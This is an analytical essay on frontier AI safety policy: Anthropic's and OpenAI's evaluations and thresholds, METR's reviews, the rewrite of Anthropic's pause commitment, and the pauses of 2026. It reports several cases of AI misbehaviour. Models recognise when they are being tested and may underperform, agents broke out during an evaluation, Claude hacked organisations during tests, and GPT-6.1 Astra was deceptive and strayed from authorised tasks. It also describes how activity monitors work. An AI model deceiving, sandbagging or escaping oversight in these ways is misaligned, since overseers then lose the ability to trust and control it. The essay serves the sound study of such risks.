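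High scores on proxies don't prove that a model can do the real task. When Anthropic looked at how its own staff used Opus 4.6, it found a significant number of research tasks that the model failed but a new researcher would have found straightforward. Unlike a researcher's everyday work, the proxies were self-contained and had clear measures of success. Opus 4.6 also passed most of the tests for the higher threshold but narrowly missed a lower checkpoint, the ability to do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. To reach that checkpoint, a model had to solve more than half of 45 difficult programming problems, and Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24. So at least one of these sets of tests was a poor measure of the ability it was meant to represent.

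Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. In one Anthropic test, which involved speeding up a piece of low-level code, the company estimated that a 200-fold speed-up represented about eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours. With the standard scaffold, the software around the model, Opus 4.6 reached at most 190-fold, below the eight-hour level. With an experimental scaffold, it reached 427-fold, above the 40-hour level. In October 2024, Anthropic had admitted that some of its earlier tests lacked much more basic techniques, such as having the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several answers, but it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

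A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or try less hard. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model "is often able to distinguish evaluations from real-world deployment", even when it doesn't mention this. Opus 4.6 remarked less often than its predecessor that it was being tested, so counting only those remarks would have made the problem appear to be shrinking. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the results were not yet badly distorted. OpenAI's framework addresses deliberate underperformance by requiring better elicitation or a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities, which is sensible but helps only once someone has noticed the underperformance.

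Short deadlines make these problems worse. Anthropic's staff, working "under time pressure", used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results. A model with bad intentions could have altered the evidence about itself. Anthropic found no sign of such intentions and did not consider the risk significant, but it warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. In 2024, the company finished a round of tests three days after its own deadline because staff were improving their elicitation. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

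Developers can also change their cut-offs. In one Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates wrote a protocol for a difficult virology task, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously said that an average below 25%, or 4.5 failures, would be an important sign of growing ability. In the document that reported Opus 4.6's result, it lowered the figure to 10%, or 1.8 failures, after consulting experts, because it thought this better reflected the obstacles people would face in a laboratory. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, so the model did not cross the threshold under either rule. But the group using the previous model had averaged 5.6, close to the old cut-off and far from the new one. The new figure may well be more realistic, but a company needs a better reason to relax a limit as its models get near it than to set one before seeing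 any results.

### The survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic's tests for automated research were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of sixteen technical staff to decide whether Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic".

The survey asked whether there was a better than 50% chance that, within three months, improved scaffolds and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of the last five had contradicted themselves elsewhere, for example by doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become less confident in the model's abilities on reflection.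 In the final count, none of the sixteen thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or was likely to within three months.

Anthropic had not set a number of positive answers at which the model would fail, though it expected a model past the threshold to get many across most kinds of work. It also considered comments from staff, who thought Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for the job. With some help, the model sometimes finished a junior researcher's week of work in less than a day. But it lacked taste, adapted poorly to new information and lost track of large bodies of code. Estimates of how much it raised people's productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

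METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised the survey in detail. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw almost no chance and someone who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box. Even if everyone had ticked it, the survey could not have shown that the risk was very low. METR also thought the wording might have nudged people towards low estimates, because the survey's title mentioned the safety level at issue and the heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

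Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. If some of the other eleven had also misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out, so the follow-up could only lower the count of higher-risk answers. METR considered this a minor problem and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It objected more strongly that Anthropic counted one of the five as a no, although that person never directly answered the question about the threshold. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in the summary of its original review. An accurate count would have been fifteen answers below 50% and one missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report, and dropped the objection from an updated review.

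METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI helps them. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had cut the time their tasks took by about 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%. Full automation may also be the wrong thing to ask about, because AI could speed up progress enormously by running every experiment, even if humans still chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, namely its own tests and the lack of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field after months of public use. Anthropic could not have used the evidence from public use in its decision, because those months came after the release. For future surveys, METR recommended more people, neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance".

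Anthropic had itself called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could cross the threshold. Its best defence is that deciding Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold would have changed little. Its policy would then have required ASL-3 security, which the model already had, and a written argument that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic had promised to write such an argument for every frontier model clearly beyond Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on subjective judgements of ability. It published the one for Opus 4.6 on February 10, shortly after the launch. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model but that its system for deciding had "broken down", and added that every other company's system was worse.

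Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that threshold. The current version does not specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because Anthropic thinks it is too early. Anthropic can instead compare a weaker model with its strongest one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, concludes that the model does not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. This is a reasonable shortcut, but any mistake in assessing the strongest model carries over to the models compared with it.

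### From "below" to "cannot rule out"

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking. Within a few months, both OpenAI and Anthropic had applied stronger biological safeguards to models they could not show were below the threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI used the same reasoning for Astra and the Critical cyber threshold.

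This reverses the burden of proof. The model in the earlier example had a 16% chance of being past the threshold. A company that acts only on proof of danger would add no safeguards to it, while a company that must rule out the danger would have to add them. The second company also has less to gain from a weak test, because it must still add safeguards if the result is unconvincing.

The safety argument then depends on the safeguards. For a determined attacker to get dangerous help, the model must have the ability and the safeguards must fail:

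chance of dangerous help = chance the model is past the threshold × chance the safeguards fail

If a model has a 4.5% chance of being past the threshold, the chance that it is past the threshold and its safeguards fail is 4.5% even if the safeguards fail every time. If the model is certainly past the threshold, the safeguards have to work 95.5% of the time to give the same protection. Anthropic's biological filters did not cover some contractors' conversations for eleven months, which would have mattered much less if the model had been too weak to help anyone cause biological harm.

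OpenAI therefore requires a second document, a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, and the evidence that it works. The company used to check safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the protected model, but it now calls that approach flawed, presumably because a low score showed only that the model refused test questions, not that it would resist someone determined to get round the refusals. Safeguard tests can also miss weaknesses, so the value of a failed search for jailbreaks depends on how hard people looked. However, a developer can keep looking after release and fix what it finds.

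"Cannot rule out" is also vague. It covers both a model with a 10% chance of being past the threshold and one with a 90% chance, which may call for different precautions. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends building a margin of safety into the threshold itself. Google's alert thresholds do something similar. When Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in spring 2025, Google thought a revision in the next few months might reach the full threshold, and it sped up its work on safeguards. Newman and colleagues welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that the company alone had decided how to determine the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and how to respond.

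### Outside checks

Newman and colleagues point out that food and drug makers aren't the sole judges of their products' safety. They want governments, universities and civil society groups to help set AI thresholds as well as check them. Their recommendations cover eight kinds of risk, including manipulation and "socioeconomic disruption", so a list written by outsiders might come closer to including emotional dependence and job loss than the companies' lists do.

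Outside checks are narrower. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, had one week to test whether Opus 4.6 could help biology experts with dangerous work. Anthropic's account of the test includes its aim but not its result. Anthropic runs no tests of its own for nuclear and radiological risks, and leaves them to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the American nuclear arsenal. To protect its secrets, the agency can't fully explain its findings to Anthropic and gives it only general measures and guidance. Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

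METR has had better access. For its review of the automated research section, it saw a non-public document about the evidence and could question Anthropic's staff. It also drew on answers to more than two dozen questions from its earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR (2026) had received an unredacted copy of that report. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication, which makes it harder for readers to know how freely METR could write, even though Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

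The review also came late. METR formally began it on March 6 and published it on May 8, three months after Opus 4.6's release. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that the review explicitly did not cover. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared in October and covered Claude Opus 4, released that May, and its successor. Reviews published months after release can improve the next assessment but can't stop a bad release.

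METR has also piloted assessments of whole companies instead of single models. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of the pilot, describes how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to study the risk from misaligned agents working inside the companies. Company-wide assessment suits dangers that arise before release, which a review of a finished product would miss.

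Anthropic's current policy has stronger rules for outside reviewers than METR's pilot arrangement did. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They see nearly everything and can publish anything except confidential details, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

These rules require outside review only for models past the research threshold, so if Anthropic wrongly decides that a model is below it, Anthropic doesn't have to let an outsider check. The trust could still have asked for a review of the August 2026 Risk Report, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes that it did not.

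## The promise to pause and how it was rewritten

Deciding that a model has crossed a threshold changes little unless the company must then act. Anthropic made the best-known promise to do so in 2023, when it pledged to stop building or releasing more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with one that depends on its competitors.

### From 2023 to version 3.0

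The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not follow its safety procedures for them. This commitment applied regardless of what rivals did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, given in Britain that November, describe such policies as a prototype for regulation and not a substitute for it.

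In October 2024 Anthropic turned the promise into a procedure. It could deploy or store a model past a threshold only with the required safeguards. If it had neither these nor an adequate stopgap, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it would not train other models as capable until its security was ready. A footnote added a wider exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge how large the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

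Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) moved rivals from the footnote to the centre of the policy.

| Policy | When Anthropic would have to stop | What rivals' behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its models outran its safety procedures | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Whenever a model needed safeguards that it could not provide, even as a stopgap | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones |
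| February 2026 | When its case for safety falls short and it either has a clear lead or faces only careful rivals | Whether the promise applies at all |

Anthropic explained the change by comparing the policy's results with what it had hoped for. As hoped, the policy pushed Anthropic's staff to build better filters, and rivals adopted similar frameworks. But Anthropic had also expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity", most clearly in biology, and the uncertain results persuaded few outsiders. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

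One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for later thresholds on its own. RAND's highest level of protection against theft is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND considers this level "currently not possible" and thinks it would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

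### What Anthropic will do alone

For each threshold, the new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The two lists differ little for known biological weapons, where Anthropic expects its existing ASL-3 protections to meet its recommendations.

The gap is much wider for new biological weapons. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to send policymakers advice on detecting such threats. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Making that argument would probably require RAND's security level 4. At the research threshold, it recommends controls that would stop even a developer's chief executive from misusing the developer's models. Anthropic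 writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

In the second of two posts titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that if the recommendations describe what it would take to keep everyone safe, a company that does less is falling short by its own standard. In response, Anthropic says it will publish the gaps, hoping this will help change public policy.

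Two new kinds of document are meant to keep up the pressure the old promise provided. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals, usually with dates, and Anthropic publicly grades itself on them. One goal was to build a way to find jailbreaks in its biological and chemical filters that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run since April. An earlier goal, to launch a set of ambitious security projects, was easier, and by April 2 Anthropic had met it and replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

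Anthropic calls the Roadmap's goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because the company is going to miss it. Staff can work toward the goals and critics can check whether Anthropic meets them, but missing one doesn't oblige Anthropic to hold back a model.

The other new documents are the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It must acknowledge a large absolute risk even if its own contribution is small. If it relies on rivals' models to justify going ahead, it must also compare their safeguards with its own and describe what it has done to warn the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than 60 pages on misalignment alone. It breaks the argument into numbered claims, lists its own limitations, and includes Claude's review of the assessment.

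In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research institute GovAI welcomed both documents because they make Anthropic more transparent, but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

### When it would still delay

The remaining promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research.

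The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may resume without that argument once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Under the second commitment, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay until its protections at least match theirs. Under the third, it will adopt a competitor's better safeguard if the burden on Anthropic would be no greater than it was on the competitor, but it need not delay to do so.

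These promises don't cover the most likely case, in which Anthropic is level with a rival that has weak safeguards. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and its rivals are not all careful, so neither promise to delay applies. They also don't apply if Anthropic can't tell how close its rivals are or how well they protect their models, since both promises require good evidence. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack that information and have to use its judgement.

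In April, Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. The company called this a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. Every developer has that freedom, so the addition describes Anthropic's intentions but gives outsiders no commitment to hold the company to.

### The later versions and their first test

Most of the later changes concern who checks the company. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, requires the company to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. Anthropic used to promise the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance, but the new version promises it to at least 200 employees and gives the others a lightly redacted copy. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of some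 information. Both reasons are plausible, but fewer people will be able to notice if a redaction hides something important.

The policy's first serious test came in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the events through successive drafts of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On October 26 the company warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

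Anthropic had not reached that conclusion about any model it had released. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, placed that model below the threshold with some uncertainty. The policy allows Anthropic to count an expected doubling in the pace of progress as well as an observed one, which is sensible because a company that waits for the data will act late. But outsiders haven't seen the forecast and so can't check it, and the filing did not specify which models Anthropic had in mind or when it expected them.

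METR had come close to the same conclusion from older data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the unredacted Risk Report implied progress at 1.97 times the normal pace, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it by July.

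Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could not have continued with a model that dramatically accelerated AI research unless it had safeguards beyond ASL-3. Under the current policy, reaching the threshold commits the company to more security work, logging, testing and outside review, but not to a pause. The appendix's promise about a clear lead could apply if a highly capable model is imminent, but only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that OpenAI, Google and everyone else are well behind.

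That month, Anthropic did postpone training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei described the delay as a proactive choice.

### The clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

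This exception is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI's ordinary requirements, including the one to halt development at Critical, apply until a rival acts. Two companies using the clause against each other could not both keep lowering their safeguards, because each would need stronger safeguards than the other. A careless third company could still lead both to lower theirs, since their safeguards need only be slightly better than the worst company's.

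Google DeepMind's language is looser. The February 2025 version of its framework said that some safeguards do society much less good if only one company adopts them, and that whether Google DeepMind adopted the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not require a rival to have released anything dangerous first.

In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model at the top level of risk, but reserved that level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Once a rival had released an equally capable model, Meta could argue that its own model no longer uniquely enabled the scenario.

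### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's case for the rewrite starts from the claim that one company's pause barely slows the field. If the leading developer is three months ahead and stops for a year, its rivals catch up after three months and carry on, so the pause delays the world's most advanced model by at most three months. If the developer is only level with its rivals, the delay is close to zero.

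The second premise is that the companies that carry on will be the less careful ones. Anthropic writes that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models, and some of its influence over other companies and governments. Anthropic concludes that its pause could leave the world less safe. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

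A table of payoffs shows what the argument depends on. Each company chooses whether to pause. The scores are invented and combine the safety of the world with the company's own success. Each pair lists the careful company's score first and its rival's second.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful company pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Careful company continues** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

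Both companies do best if both pause. But the careful company gets its worst result if it pauses alone, so its choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. If p is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 4p on average, and continuing is worth

3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Pausing is better when 4p is greater than 1 + 2p, that is, when p is above 50%. Anthropic's position amounts to thinking p is well below that.

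The calculation treats p as fixed, but critics of the first premise think a leader's pause would change it. Suppose the rival will certainly continue if the careful company does, but might pause if the careful company pauses. Continuing is then worth 1, and pausing is worth 4 times the chance that the rival also pauses, so pausing is better if that chance is above 25%.

Anthropic has reason to take this seriously, because its strategy relies on rivals copying it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this strategy the "Race to the Top" and gives an example from recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in that practice. Rivals might copy a pause too, but this example is weak evidence that they would, because publishing a framework or copying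 a popular practice costs a rival little, while a pause could cost it billions of dollars in sales.

The dispute extends to governments. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an international agreement. In this plan, if China raced ahead anyway, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He does support going more slowly.

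A different weakness of the second premise is that any developer can believe it is the careful one. If OpenAI and Anthropic each distrust the other's safeguards, both can use the argument to continue, which leads to the outcome in the bottom right corner of the table. Rivals do not always continue, either. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its work with Astra in August when it could not rule out the Critical cyber threshold.

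Any case for staying at the front has to take account of a drawback. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he thinks it gives Anthropic more power to push other companies to improve. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages others to do both. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place, which Amodei partly accepts. A company that paused training larger models could also keep studying the ones it already had. Its research would become less relevant as the field moved on, but this would take months, and a pause might be over by then.

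The answer changes if being the only company to continue is worth 5 points instead of 3. Continuing then beats pausing whatever the rival does, and the rival would not follow a pause, since it would get 5 by continuing and only 4 by pausing. No promise can solve that problem, however it is worded. Somebody outside the companies would have to change the scores, for example through a law with penalties. Anthropic writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to make a case for safety and whether the case was good enough.

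### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the promise was to some extent conditional on what rivals did from the start. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast".

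A reader outside Anthropic commented on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the first version of the policy. The reader argued that the policy did not strictly require Anthropic to pause until it had sufficient safeguards, and that the company was unlikely to do so in practice. The reader thought the company's presentation had misled the AI safety community about this.

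Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the first of his two posts, is harsher. He credits Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argues that people had relied on them when making important decisions. He says that breaking them, even for a strong reason, makes it harder to trust Anthropic and harder for companies and governments to coordinate. He advises readers to treat the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

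The 2024 footnote is a good defence against the charge that Anthropic hid its right to change course, but it does less to justify the rewrite itself. The footnote would have applied if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic changed the policy while conceding that this situation had not arisen. It also replaced the exception, which it would have had to invoke and justify, with a general rule that leaves most decisions to its own judgement.

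According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky thinks the old strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Karnofsky believes a company's safety practices can influence the law without being ironclad, because governments can treat what companies already do as a minimum. GovAI also thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep written commitments it won't follow. But it worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their policies without adding anything in return. It concludes that the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how its rivals respond.

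Some critics suspect the real reason was money. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts an exchange in October between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group. Calvin listed the rewritten policy and deals for $500 billion of computing power among reasons to doubt the company. Amodei replied by citing decisions that had cost Anthropic business, including its broad biology filters, the delay to Mythos and its clash with the US defence department. Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions were costly but thought other considerations had forced several of them.

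Both lists are accurate but limited, and neither shows what Anthropic's leaders were thinking in February. Anthropic certainly had the commercial incentive, since a company that expects to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power can't easily stop selling the products that run on it. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to judge when the argument about rivals applies.

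### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But each company writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic's 2023 promise had been part of such a framework, the law would have required the company to keep that promise until it published a replacement.

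New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November that fines reach $1 million for a first violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor brought the law much closer to California's.

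Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July. The audits would improve on relying on a company's own account, because an auditor could find that the company had ignored its rules. But if those rules contain no duty to pause, the company can pass the audit without considering a pause.

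The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a pause. Developers who sign it commit to keep developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to take measures such as withholding or withdrawing it if they don't. But signing is optional, and developers set their own criteria for "acceptable". None of the four specifies a capability level at which every developer has to stop.

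OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 shows how a company can satisfy these rules without making all its promises legally binding. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework as a separate document, so commitments that appear only there remain voluntary. The Frontier Governance Framework covers more kinds of danger, but its exploratory categories contain little that a regulator can enforce.

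Anthropic has made a similar division, meeting its legal duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describing the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Calvin also complains that the compliance framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company, where the dangers of automated research would appear first.

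## Actual pauses and proposals for shared thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work in the second half of 2026, although their written policies seldom required it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing others, and that OpenAI was also pausing some work.

| Developer and date | What stopped | How long | Stated reason | Did a published threshold require it? | What ended it |
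|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Monitoring and security had to keep up with the models | Apparently not, judging by the dates | Safer research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Still on hold on August 18 | Too little evidence of alignment | OpenAI cited none | OpenAI set no date |
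| OpenAI, from August 7 | Work with Astra that fell short of new security rules | Varied | Astra might have Critical cyber ability | Yes | Moving each workload to a safer system |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI's statement gives no length | Safety and security work | OpenAI cited none | OpenAI's statement gives no details |
| OpenAI, September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October launch shelved | Poor results in alignment tests | No capability threshold | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
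| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of safety and security | No | Anthropic will review its progress in January |

### OpenAI's summer halts

Right after the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models meant for release. During this two-week pause, it strengthened its research systems, tried to break into them, and extended its monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never paused any part of AI development over safety concerns before.

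The Hugging Face break-in is the most likely trigger for the pause, although Fortune links it to the Preparedness Framework, which committed OpenAI to halting development at the Critical level. The dates don't fit Fortune's explanation very well. If the two weeks were over when OpenAI announced the pause on August 18, the pause must have started by August 4, at least three days before the company says it found that Astra might be Critical. On July 30, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Sam Altman as saying that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, though he may have meant the earlier, broader stoppage. In August, however, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

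The framework did restrict work on Astra itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Eleven days later, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment research. Of the six halts, this is the only one clearly caused by a published capability threshold. Even under "halt development", Astra training and evaluations that met the new rules could continue.

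OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for a different reason. It wanted to train and test models on a smaller scale first, to check their behaviour and its own safeguards. That is sensible if bad behaviour appears in small runs, but some may emerge only at full size. OpenAI did not say what score or other result would allow the run to begin.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The one cost it put a number on is monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators. With an overhead of about 20%, the share of the monitored work that a company can still do on fixed hardware is

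100 ÷ 120 ≈ 83%

Losing a sixth of the monitored work for a year is like stopping it for two months, about four times as long as the pause. The true loss varies widely between workloads, but permanent safeguards can evidently slow a company more than a short, well-publicized pause.

### A second pause and a withheld model

OpenAI paused again in September. In its November 30 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, it wrote that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost", which it did not quantify. Pausing evaluation as well as training was a reasonable precaution, since the July agents had broken out during an evaluation.

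OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

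OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 because of what the model tended to do, and policies on loss of control seem to need this kind of trigger. A capability threshold could not have produced the decision, because OpenAI had rated the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical and was already selling it. But without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell how badly GPT-6.1 failed or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard to a model it needed more urgently. Customers also still had GPT-6 Astra, so withholding its successor was a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than withdrawing a product would have been.

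### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic at first saw no need for a pause like OpenAI's. In August it said its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one, Axios reported. This confidence was hard to justify, because less than three weeks earlier Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests.

By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from that month to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection. Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one had caused the delay, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

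Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how the company is using the delay. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considers that number typical of what AI now uncovers across the industry. If he is right, companies that haven't looked as hard probably have thousands of similar flaws.

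Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Both claims can be true, because Anthropic could lose much of its lead over OpenAI while the date at which somebody builds a dangerous model hardly changes, particularly as Anthropic's other research continues. Moving more than 100 people away from their usual work might slow the company more than the delay itself.

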